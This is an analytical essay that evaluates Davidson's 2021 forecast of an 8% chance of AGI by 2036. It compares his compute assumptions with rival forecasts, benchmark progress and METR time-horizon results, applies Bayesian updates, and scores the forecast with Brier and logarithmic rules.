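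Spending would have to double about every six months to reach $1 billion by 2025. Cotra thought this was consistent with recent growth and with the resources of companies such as Google. She thought several companies were enthusiastic enough about deep learning to pay for training runs costing a few hundred million dollars, even if it had so far produced only promising research. She also suspected that companies had already trained unreleased models with two to eight times the compute of AlphaStar, a StarCraft-playing program that was among the largest published systems.

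Cotra based her estimate for 2040 on what companies could afford. Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019. Such companies were worth around ten times their cash, and she thought one of them might borrow 10% to 50% of its market value, another $100 billion to $500 billion, for a project that could transform the economy. She concluded that a company could spend hundreds of billions on the whole project. Salaries, data and smaller experiments would bring the total to two to ten times the cost of the final training run, which left about $100 billion for that run.

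Cotra based the limit of 1% of GDP on earlier national projects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo programme cost about 3.6% over its four peak years.

Cotra's central forecast had spending grow from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040, which at a steady rate implies about $29 billion in 2036. She rounded the doubling time to two years, which gives $45 billion. Davidson's $100 billion figure for 2036 was therefore well above her central path, while his $1 billion figure for that year matched her forecast for 2025. Even her conservative forecast for 2025, $300 million, was three times his conservative figure for 2036.

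Davidson had reasons to be more cautious than his colleague Cotra. She thought it quite likely that somebody would complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021, but publicly known costs stayed at around $10 million. In 2022 she became less confident of a $1 billion run by 2025, because technology shares had fallen sharply. Her original forecast was nearly right, as training Grok 4 in 2025 cost roughly $800 million at rental prices.

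### Forecasts from the next two years

Many people who made forecasts shortly after March 2021, with more information, did not foresee the growth in training compute, which suggests that it was not easy to foresee in March.

In January 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published *AI and Compute: How Much Longer Can Computing Power Drive AI Progress?* They predicted that growth in training compute would soon slow because training runs were becoming too expensive, AI chips were in limited supply, and very large models were hard to divide among many processors.

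Others were revising estimates of the trend. *Transformative AI and Compute* (lennart, 2021), a summary of a series of posts from that September, put the doubling time at 6.2 months from 2012 to mid-2021, nearly twice as long as OpenAI's estimate. In February 2022 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, some of whom later founded Epoch AI, published *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. As Epoch AI recounts, they found that the compute of notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, but that the compute of the largest models had grown more slowly since 2016. It doubled about every ten months, or grew 2.3-fold a year, slightly less than in Davidson's aggressive case.

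In January 2021, two months before Davidson's report, Metaculus opened another question, *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021), on which forecasters predicted the size of the largest training run at a series of dates. For one of these dates, the median forecast was about 17,000 petaflop/s-days, five times the compute used to train GPT-3, and the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 7,700 to 37,300. The result was 13,500, so these forecasters expected slightly too much growth. At two later dates, Metaculus recorded results of 31,700 and then 321,000. This tenfold increase was roughly as large as all the growth from AlphaGo Zero to the first of those two results.

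The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) provides the clearest evidence of how hard it was to forecast future compute. From June to October 2022, 169 people, including 80 "superforecasters" who had done exceptionally well in earlier tournaments, forecast long-term risks and related trends. The superforecasters' median estimate for the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. Hadshar points out that Epoch AI's cost estimates already showed by 2023 that this was too low.

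The superforecasters also expected spending to grow slowly after that. Their medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that it would double every 8.4 years, compared with about every two years in Cotra's draft. If spending grew at a steady rate between those two dates, the most expensive run of 2036 would cost about $94 million, almost exactly the figure Davidson had offered as a low case eighteen months earlier. His low case was therefore the typical expectation of a group with an excellent forecasting record. The tournament's other experts generally came closer to Cotra.

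Hadshar reports that the teams gave several reasons for their estimates. Costs had stayed near $10 million for several years, Meta and Google were cutting budgets, and companies seemed to be running short of text for training language models. Forecasters with low estimates mostly multiplied the current cost by a modest factor. Those with high estimates started from company budgets or the cost of national projects and assumed that spending would rise quickly to that level. Davidson's two original cases correspond to these two approaches.

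To support its forecast of low spending, one team cited AI Impacts' argument that the trend would soon become unaffordable. But by that argument the trend would end at $20 billion or $200 billion, far above anything the superforecasters expected. The fact that spending can't grow tenfold a year forever is no reason to think it will stay near its present level.

*XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* notes that the superforecasters also did not know how much OpenAI was spending on GPT-4 when the tournament closed. Forecasters in Metaculus' *Most expensive AI training run by year* came closer on cost than the superforecasters did. For a year that has since resolved, their median was $128 million and the result was $178 million.

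The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual participants in the tournament failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. The result covers 38 questions on subjects from climate technology to nuclear weapons, many of them about things that change slowly. It supports extending trends, but a forecaster in 2021 first had to choose whether to extend the rapid compute growth from 2012 to 2017 or the near standstill that followed.

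### A comparison without hindsight

Comparing Davidson's assumptions with Grok 4 shows how accurate they were, but not how reasonable they were when he made them. The same is true of Crox's report card on later forecasts, which relied on data from 2020 to 2025 that, as Astral Codex Ten notes, earlier forecasters did not have. A fairer test is to compare Davidson's figures with other estimates of the same quantity, for the same year, that people had reason to make at the time.

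Extending OpenAI's trend would also have misled Davidson. Tenfold growth a year from GPT-3 would have overshot Grok 4's training compute by a factor of about seventy, and a steady path to $1 billion fell short of it by roughly the same factor.

Epoch AI came close to removing hindsight by fitting trends only to models released before GPT-3. It found that training compute grew 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times a year for the ten largest at any given time. Starting from GPT-3, these rates give 1.1 × 10²⁶ and 5.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the time of Grok 4, and the actual figure was 5 × 10²⁶. Both rates exceed the 2.5 times a year in Davidson's aggressive case.

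This check still relies partly on hindsight. Epoch AI assembled most of its database after 2021, and a model can count as notable because more than a thousand later papers cite it. Davidson had OpenAI's much smaller dataset. Neither trend could have continued until 2036. Even with growth of 3.2 times a year and a hundredfold fall in prices, the largest run of 2036 would cost about $5.5 trillion. The trends predicted the next five years well, but a forecast for 2036 depended mainly on where spending would level off.

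The table converts the main estimates into the cost of the most expensive run in 2036 and the growth in compute since GPT-3, using Davidson's assumption about prices throughout. In the two rows based on doubling times, each trend is assumed to last the full sixteen years.

| Basis | Year of source | Costliest run in 2036 | Growth in compute, 2020–2036 (factors of ten) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the two-year doubling of 1959–2012 | 2018 | $12 million | 2.4 |
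| XPT superforecasters, steady path | 2022 | $94 million | 3.3 |
| Davidson's conservative case | 2021 | $100 million | 3.3 |
| Davidson's middle case | 2021 | $1 billion | 4.3 |
| Carey's limit for a company | 2018 | $20 billion | 5.6 |
| Ten-month doubling of the largest models | 2022 | $28 billion | 5.8 |
| Cotra's path | 2020 | $29–45 billion | 5.8–6.0 |
| Davidson's aggressive case | 2021 | $100 billion | 6.3 |
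| Carey's limit for the US government | 2018 | $200 billion | 6.6 |

Davidson's range of $100 million to $100 billion holds up well. It includes Cotra's path and Carey's limit for a company, and the superforecasters' later figure is just below it. The largest training run had barely grown since 2017, and future spending depended on profits that no AI company had yet made, so a thousandfold range was reasonable. The low figure is less extreme than its 22-fold growth in spending makes it seem, because with falling prices it still implied faster growth in compute than between 1959 and 2012.

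Davidson's middle figure of $1 billion is harder to defend. Of the sources available in March 2021, only Cotra's draft included a spending forecast for the whole period. Davidson was already using that draft, and Cotra commented on his report. Her forecast for 2036 was 29 to 45 times his $1 billion. He could reasonably have chosen a lower number, as the superforecasters later did with more information, but he needed to justify such a large difference. In the section of his report where he defends the $100 million and the $100 billion, he doesn't mention the $1 billion.

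If Davidson had used Cotra's path instead of the $1 billion, his model would have given about 8.5% in March 2021. His own figure gave 7.4%, and the fast-growth case of 7.5 factors of ten gives 9.6%. He could therefore have made about half of the correction from 7.4% to 9.6% at the time.

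## What the priors left out: evidence of what AI systems can do

Correcting the estimate of compute raises the 2021 forecast by only about two percentage points, because the model includes how much compute people use but not what they build with it. Suppose the largest training run grows a thousandfold after 2020 and nobody develops AGI. The extra compute might produce GPT-4 and its successors, or it might produce programs no better than GPT-3. In either case, the person who went into isolation in 1956 gets the same message, and under the research anchor the chance that the next tenfold increase in compute leads to AGI falls from 2.2% to 2.0%.

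### What the isolated forecaster may know

Davidson allows this person to know that a scientific field set out in 1956 to build AGI, that science has produced many important technologies, and that most relevant experts think AGI is possible in principle. But they may not use anything about the methods or achievements of AI research. That rules out extrapolating progress, estimating how far the field has come, comparing AI systems with brains, and asking AI researchers when they expect AGI. It even rules out the modest judgment that the best systems are still too far from AGI for it to arrive before 2023.

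The boundary between allowed and excluded evidence is inconsistent in places. It allows experts' opinion that AGI is possible but excludes their opinion about when it will arrive. Davidson also concedes that the ImageNet result, which he uses to convert compute into research, isn't strictly allowed.

The priors leave out evidence of what AI systems can do because people disagree sharply about how close those systems are to AGI, and a prior gives them a starting point before they settle that. Someone who starts at 5% can then ask whether the other evidence points higher, lower or in no clear direction.

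An appendix to the 2021 report lists the main kinds of evidence that should move the estimate, including the gap between AI and human abilities. In 2021 AI systems were nowhere near matching humans at running a company, writing a novel, being a good parent or conducting scientific research, and progress didn't seem fast enough to change that within a few years. Davidson expected this to lower the chance of AGI in the near term. How much it should lower the chance, and for how long, depends on how large the gap looks, how quickly it is closing, how steady progress will be, and how reliable these judgments are. His simplest correction, which assumes no AGI by the end of 2025, gives the 4.6% mentioned earlier.

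The other evidence on the list either supported a higher probability of AGI than the prior or was mixed. Surveys of AI researchers and Cotra's report both gave higher probabilities for the coming decades than the prior did, though Cotra's were only slightly higher. The mixed evidence came from economic trends. Output per person in the United States has grown steadily for 150 years, which is a reason to doubt that any technology will soon speed growth up, but many models fitted to the long-run growth of the world economy predict an acceleration this century. Davidson didn't combine this evidence into a final estimate.

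He also admits that his researcher rules leave out some evidence. Rapid growth in the number of researchers is evidence that earlier research went well, because people join a field that is succeeding. The same applies to compute, since a company that pays $800 million for a training run has probably seen good results from a cheaper one. A shrewd person in isolation could infer something about AI systems from the spending, but the model doesn't include that inference.

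### How many steps remain

When Davidson modeled AGI as requiring several separate achievements, the calendar-year forecast rose only from 4.2% to between 5.4% and 6.9%. The calculation also shows how much the isolated forecaster doesn't know.

Take two independent achievements. To keep the chance of AGI within a century at 25%, each needs a first-trial probability of about 1/100. The chance of reaching one of them within n years is then n/(99 + n), which is 39% by 2020 and 45% by 2036. Squaring these gives the chance of having both, 15.4% by 2020 and 20.0% by 2036. Since nobody had both by 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 is

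(20.0 − 15.4) / (100 − 15.4) = 5.4%

This forecast is an average over two situations that the forecaster can't tell apart. There is a 56% chance that only one achievement is missing, in which case AGI has an 8.9% chance of arriving by 2036, and a 44% chance that both are missing, in which case it has a 0.8% chance. Someone who could see from the state of the field that both were missing would divide the forecast by about seven.

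Adding achievements widens the spread of forecasts. With ten achievements, each with a first-trial probability of 1/17, the forecast is 6.1%. Someone who knew that one was left would forecast 17%, and someone who knew that three were left would forecast 0.5%.

In the sequential version, the steps must come in order, and researchers can finish at most one a year. Davidson simulated this version because it has no simple formula. With ten steps, the yearly chance of AGI stays low for decades and overtakes the simple model's after about fifty years. By 2020 the two models roughly agree, since only one step may be left. Davidson wouldn't accept a version with so many steps that AGI was out of reach before 2020, since nobody in 1956 could reasonably have been sure of that.

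Both versions make the strong assumption that the achievements are independent. If researchers had completed 997 out of 1,000, the model would still treat the last three as hard, because researchers had failed at each of them for decades. Someone who had seen one method achieve hundreds of the others in quick succession would be more hopeful about the rest. Large language models are an example of such linked progress, because the same systems improved at mathematics, exam questions and programming together.

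### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

In August 2021, five months after Davidson's report, Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI performance on four benchmarks, or standard tests. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt 2022) describes the first results. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave probability distributions for the best score on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, and competed for $5,000 on each question. The benchmarks included MATH, which consists of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level.

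The best system in August 2021 scored 6.9% on MATH. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. They had given very little probability to scores this high on either test. Progress was also slightly faster than they forecast on a video test, but slower on a test of recognizing images deliberately altered to cause errors. Steinhardt also commissioned a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record, which gave only about a one in four chance that a system would score above 50.3% on MATH by 2026.

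Chance partly explains the size of the forecasters' error on MATH. The record score came from Google's Minerva, which appeared on the day the question closed. Had the question closed a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have been too optimistic. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, and Eli Lifland, who took part, thought this might explain the error on MMLU.

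But an accident of timing can't explain how quickly scores on MATH kept rising. The contest's forecasters had expected a score of about 52% by mid-2025. Barnett (2021) posted a similar question on Metaculus, *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025*, which resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025.

The 2022 tournament that produced such low forecasts of training costs also asked about AI capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute has scored the 38 of its 172 questions that have known answers. This table gives the probability that each group assigned to what later happened:

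| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In the first stage of the tournament, around July 2022, the superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). Minerva had just reached 50%, and Steinhardt thinks they had not accounted for that result.

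These forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the Forecasting Research Institute puts the actual figure at 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram, but it cost $7.50. Across all the resolved questions, they were about as accurate as the domain experts.

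Later forecasts of AI were better. Steinhardt published his own in July 2022, and a year later the results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for that year's benchmarks were mostly close, although the one for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 points too low. People who made forecasts in 2021 and 2022 were therefore the most surprised. If Davidson had used evidence of capabilities in March 2021, he would have had to interpret it at a time when good forecasters were misreading it.

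### AI capabilities in late 2026

The best-known measure of AI agents is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR paid people to do the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded, according to the blog post *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of nearly two hours.

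By January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, recalls forecasting that month that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative.

METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put growth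 before 2024 at about threefold a year and forecast that the faster pace would end in 2026 or 2027.

The trend is more reliable than the horizon estimated for any one model. Few people have attempted the longest tasks, so METR has to estimate many of their lengths. Its 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

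However, multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but the gains of 2026 were at task lengths well beyond 30 minutes.

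AI systems won gold at the mathematics Olympiad in 2025 and have since proved results that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. Mathematics, like much of programming, suits reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answer.

AI does worse where nobody can check the answer quickly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are ordinary parts of intellectual work, so current systems don't meet Davidson's definition of AGI. A 50% success rate on week-long tasks doesn't meet it either, and the tasks cover a limited range. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the earlier set of tasks as a test of the skills needed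 for research and software engineering.

Davidson says his framework is less useful when people can measure a project's progress and speed, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip. The time horizon, which nobody had in 2021, is a partial measure of this kind. At the current doubling time, AI would manage tasks that take a person a working year (about 2,000 hours) by about the middle of 2028. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would manage them by early 2030. But this extrapolation applies only to the kinds of task METR measures, and it doesn't show when AI will be able to judge which tasks are worth doing.

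### How much of the progress came from compute

These gains support a compute rule if compute produced most of them, but if better algorithms did, increases in compute may matter less than they seem to. Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, the compute used in the largest training run grew 4.3-fold a year, and Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms were equivalent to about another threefold increase a year. Together, these raised effective compute about 13-fold a year, with raw compute accounting for 57% of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

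The share of progress that came from scale varies by benchmark. Steinhardt attributes the rise on MMLU up to mid-2023 mainly to scale, because GPT-4 set the record with no special training for the test. On MATH, the best score rose by about 18 points in the same year, and he had expected a larger and better-trained model to add about 6 points. He attributes the rest mainly to OpenAI's training of GPT-4 on correct step-by-step solutions written by a model. OpenAI did this only to make the format consistent.

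"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" (2021) found that scores rose very slowly with model size, and argued that better algorithms would be necessary. Minerva's jump to 50% on MATH partly supports this view. Minerva was a large model, but Google had also trained it further on 26 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text.

The gains of 2026 are harder to explain by bigger training runs. Between January and November, the longest time horizon rose from about five hours to about forty, although no known run was larger than Grok 4's. McCandlish attributes the gains in Anthropic's models to better algorithms. AI may be contributing to that work. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November, according to which AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic.

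Compute still mattered. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use compute, and the leading companies' spending on compute has been growing severalfold a year. Reinforcement learning also uses compute. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of total compute, because companies could no longer expand it as quickly as they had from a small base. Some of what people call algorithmic progress is therefore growth in compute that is missed by measuring only the largest training run.

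The research anchor also has the odd property that faster algorithmic progress lowers its forecast. Davidson assumed that algorithms improve at the rate seen on ImageNet, about 1.7-fold a year, and that one doubling of total research is worth five doublings of compute. If algorithms instead improve threefold a year, one doubling of research is worth about ten doublings of compute, and his table gives 4.4% for the $100 million case, down from 7%. The forecast falls because the chance assigned to each doubling of research stays the same, so each doubling of compute counts for less.

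### Updating the prior without counting compute twice

Bayes' rule gives the standard way to add evidence to a prior:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if AGI arrives by 2036 / chance of the evidence if it doesn't)

A reasonable starting point is the 5.4% probability of AGI by 2036 from the model with 7.5 factors of ten of compute growth and no AGI by the end of 2026, which is odds of 5.4 to 94.6. Updating on the results in the tournament table requires judging how likely they were if AGI is coming by 2036 and how likely they were if it isn't. Suppose they had a 60% chance if it is. That chance is below 100% because AGI might follow from a breakthrough made after those results.

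The tournament gives a rough estimate of the other number, the probability of these results in a world without early AGI. Most participants thought early AGI unlikely, so the probabilities they gave for the results should be close to that number. With the superforecasters' 10%, the ratio is 6 and the forecast rises to 26%. With the domain experts' 25%, the ratio is 2.4 and the forecast rises to 12%.

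Both answers count compute twice. The high test scores surprised the superforecasters partly because they had expected training runs to stay cheap. But the 5.4% already includes the actual growth in compute, so the two probabilities in the ratio must be those of someone who knew about that growth but not about the scores. If knowing about the growth raises them from 60% and 10% to 80% and 40%, the ratio falls from 6 to 2, and the forecast is 10% instead of 26%.

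Starting from a prior that ignores compute also avoids the mistake. The calendar-year rule gives a chance of 10/(299 + 80), or 2.6%, for the ten years from 2027 to 2036. Applying the superforecasters' ratio of 6 is legitimate here, because the calculation hasn't yet included compute, and it raises the forecast to 14%.

Treating each benchmark as separate evidence is a worse error. The same advances in language models raised all four results, so they are largely one piece of evidence. Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities as if the results were independent gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000, which would outweigh almost any prior.

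The weaknesses of AI systems are also evidence about when AGI will arrive. Suppose models had an 80% chance of still failing to design useful tests in 2026 if AGI arrives by 2036, and a 95% chance if it doesn't. The ratio is 0.84, so seeing this failure lowers a 10% probability of AGI by 2036 to about 9%. If AGI arrives by the end of 2027, the chance of the same failure in 2026 might be only 10%, which would cut the odds of AGI by that date almost tenfold. This is why Davidson expected the gap between AI and people to matter mostly for near-term forecasts.

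### A prior, or a forecast with the evidence missing

The best defence of the omission is that Davidson set out to supply a starting point and said so. The evidence he left out was also easy to misread in 2021. He correctly thought it lowered the near-term odds, but skilled forecasters who studied AI benchmarks that year underestimated progress over the next twelve months. A prior that doesn't depend on such readings also shows how strong the evidence must be to change the forecast. To get from 5.4% to even odds, someone must believe that, after accounting for growth in compute, what AI systems can do is 17.5 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't.

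The opposing argument is that a probability that would be the same whether GPT-4 succeeded or failed gives little information about AGI. Davidson partly agrees. He says there is no point in forming a prior when the excluded evidence is reliable and informative enough, such as when Apple has already announced an iPhone's release date. He also says the framework is less useful for projects with clear precursors, such as a large civilisation on Mars, where it would be better at predicting when the first signs will appear.

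AGI in 2021 was not much like an announced iPhone, so a prior could reasonably leave out the evidence of what AI systems could do. But quoting the resulting 8% as the chance of AGI was never reasonable, and it is even less so now. Correcting five years of compute growth moved the forecast by about two percentage points, whereas a likelihood ratio of only 2 for the capability evidence moves it by nearly five.

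But that ratio is a guess. The examples above range from 10% to 26% for the same test results, and there are no past arrivals of AGI to check the likelihoods against. A critic who rejects Davidson's 1/300 because it rests on intuition has the same reason to distrust an update based on what AI systems can do.

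## Scoring an 8% forecast before 2036, alone and against its rivals

A forecast that gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving by the end of 2036 gets its final score when somebody builds AGI or the deadline passes. Until then, a scorer can check that AGI hasn't arrived, score the forecast on the years that have passed, and estimate which of two rival forecasts is likely to score better.

### Has AGI already arrived?

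To count as AGI under Davidson's definition, a program must meet conditions on ability and cost as well as being general. People who say AGI has already arrived have a fair point about generality. A chess program can only play chess, while a single language model writes poetry, summarises documents, describes images and writes code. Twenty years ago, almost anyone would have called such a model AGI.

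Current systems still aren't capable enough to count as AGI. For example, they fail at designing useful tests of AI. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, grants in *My AI Opinions* (June 2026) that AI is in one sense already smart enough for most knowledge work, since it can answer questions in quantum physics. But he thinks it still gets confused, makes things up, and lacks initiative and awareness of its situation. His bar for AGI, 90% of knowledge-work jobs, is lower than Davidson's, and he gives it only a 50% chance of being met by 2034. Anthropic officially forecast that what it calls "powerful AI" would arrive in early 2027, one of the shortest timelines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting* restates that forecast precisely enough to check and argues that it probably won't come true.

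The cost condition is harder to judge. Crox's 2025 report card, *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, cites a METR test in which models from late 2024 matched about four hours of a human researcher's work for roughly a tenth of the cost. On harder problems a model has to generate far more text, and a commenter on *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors*, a LessWrong post, argues that this soon costs more than hiring people. The condition could decide the result in 2036, because Davidson's question resolves as "no AGI" if a system can do everything an expert can but costs ten times the expert's wage. It is better to agree on that now.

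### Marking the years that have gone by

Davidson's model implies about a 3.6% chance of AGI by the end of 2025. His forecast for AGI before 2036 was 8.0% in 2021, and 4.6% assuming no AGI by the end of 2025. Dividing the 92.0% chance of no AGI in the first forecast by the 95.4% chance in the second gives about a 96.4% chance of no AGI by the end of 2025.

Some rival forecasts gave AGI a higher probability over this period. According to Epoch AI's review of AGI forecasts, the 314 people who had answered Metaculus's AGI question by October 2022 together gave it about a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. AGI didn't arrive, so Davidson's forecast did slightly better. That outcome was 0.964/0.90, or 1.07, times as likely on his forecast as on theirs. Someone who trusted both equally beforehand should now trust them 52 to 48 in Davidson's favor. Hardly anyone expected AGI by now, so its absence is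 only weak evidence about who is right about 2036.

### Two scoring rules and a break-even point

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. Under both rules, lower is better and a perfect forecast scores 0.

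| Forecast | Brier, AGI by 2036 | Brier, no AGI | Logarithmic, AGI by 2036 | Logarithmic, no AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.846 | 0.006 | 2.53 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If there is no AGI by 2036, the 8% forecast beats the 50% forecast by 0.24 on the Brier score. If there is, it loses by 0.60. Which of them to back depends on how likely you now think AGI is. If your own probability is q, the Brier score you should expect for a forecast of p is

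q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on p, so the forecast closest to your own probability has the best expected score. The midpoint of 8% and 50% is 29%, so the 50% forecast has the better expected score if your probability is above 29%, and the 8% forecast does if it is below.

The logarithmic score punishes a forecaster more severely for giving a low probability to something that happens, so its break-even point is lower:

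q = ln(0.92/0.5) / [ln(0.92/0.5) + ln(0.5/0.08)] = 0.61/2.44 = 25%

Someone who puts AGI by 2036 at 26% should therefore expect the 8% forecast to score better than the 50% forecast on the Brier score (0.225 against 0.250, where lower is better) but worse on the logarithmic score (0.72 against 0.69, where lower is also better). The rerun model's 5.4% is far below both break-even points, and so is the 10% that results from updating it on AI capabilities without counting compute twice. To prefer the 50% forecast, a person has to reject the prior or think the capability evidence is much stronger than that update assumes.

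AGI arriving by 2036 would be stronger evidence against the 8% forecast than its absence would be in favor. AGI by 2036 is 6.25 times as likely under the 50% forecast as under the 8% forecast, while no AGI is only 1.84 times as likely under the 8% forecast. Someone who initially considered the two forecasts equally credible would give the 50% forecast a probability of 86% if AGI arrived, but would give the 8% forecast only 65% if it didn't. The 8% forecast would therefore still be open to dispute if 2037 began without AGI.

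### The rivals of 2020 to 2022

Cotra's biological anchors report, which Open Philanthropy circulated as a draft in 2020, gave about a 15% chance of "transformative" AI, rather than AGI, by 2036. In a 2021 AXRP interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined transformative AI as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

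A few months after Davidson's report, Karnofsky combined several of Open Philanthropy's studies in *AI Timelines* (2021). He estimated the probability of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He also summarised a survey in which AI researchers gave about 20% by 2036 and 50% by 2060, though a minority who were asked a slightly different question gave much later dates. A 2022 survey by AI Impacts found similar probabilities of 12% by 2030 and 40% by 2050. Only 738 of the 4,271 researchers contacted answered, and people who expect AGI soon may have been more likely to reply.

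Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thought AGI was much closer. He called Cotra's report the best thing anyone had written on the subject and wanted everyone to start from her model, but he thought AGI would need far less compute than she estimated. A commenter on the December 2025 post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* says Kokotajlo remembers giving a 50% chance by 2030. This recollection dates from after ChatGPT appeared, so it deserves less weight than a number published at the time.

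Cotra moved a long way towards him in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* she raised her probability for 2036 to 35% and brought her median forward from 2050 to 2040. Her main reason was that she now thought automating most machine-learning research would be enough, whereas she had been picturing AI that could do nearly all remote work, particularly scientific research. If people would need ten years to get from there to an AI scientist, a system that made the field ten times faster would cut that to one year. She had also come to think that early systems could automate this research without learning new skills as efficiently as people do. She attributed most of the change to thinking and discussion, and less of it to events in the world.

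If you think the probability of AGI before 2036 is higher than the figure in the table's last column, you should expect the rival forecast to get a better Brier score than Davidson's 8%. The 2036 figures for the 2022 survey, Metaculus and the forecasting group Samotsvety are approximate because they are linear interpolations between the dates for which Epoch AI gives figures.

| Forecast | Made in | By 2036 | Median year | Break-even against 8% |
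|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 2021 | 8% | After 2100 | |
| Karnofsky | 2021 | Over 10% | About 2060 | Over 9% |
| Cotra, biological anchors | 2020 | 15% | 2050 | 12% |
| AI Impacts survey | 2022 | 20% | 2059 | 14% |
| Cotra, revised | 2022 | 35% | 2040 | 22% |
| Samotsvety | 2022–23 | 38% | 2043 | 23% |
| Metaculus | 2022 | 43% | 2039 | 26% |
| Kokotajlo, as recalled | Before ChatGPT | Over 50% | 2030 | Over 29% |

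The table, which has Davidson's forecast at the bottom, mixes two kinds of forecast. Epoch AI separates models, which help people form a prior, from judgments, which should already include everything the forecaster knows. Among outside-view models, Davidson's gave AGI a fairly high probability. One rival model counts the major discoveries in AI since 1945 and extends the trend in a straight line. Another is based on how many times the economy doubled between past transformations such as farming and industry. Both give 8% by 2050, compared with 11% for Davidson's model. Samotsvety moved its forecast for AGI much earlier in an update, largely because its members shifted from outside-view models to evidence about AI itself.

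The forecasts also concern different events. Samotsvety asked when a system could pass for human in a demanding version of the Turing test, against a person with access to experts. That could happen years before software can do every job at a competitive price, which may explain part of the gap between 38% and 8%.

### What happened when a forecast put compute at the centre

Cotra's report is the natural comparison for anyone who thinks Davidson gave compute too little weight, because she built her whole forecast around compute. She estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, lowered that amount each year to account for expected improvements in algorithms, and estimated when someone could afford that much compute.

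She used six anchors for the starting amount, with medians from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. Three of them assume a neural network about as powerful as a human brain and differ in how long the system must act before it gets feedback on its performance. Training needs about 10³¹ FLOP if that takes seconds and about 10³⁸ if it takes years. The highest anchor is the computation that evolution used. *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's summary of the report, gives a weighted probability of 10% that somebody could afford the training by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The AI itself might come somewhat later.

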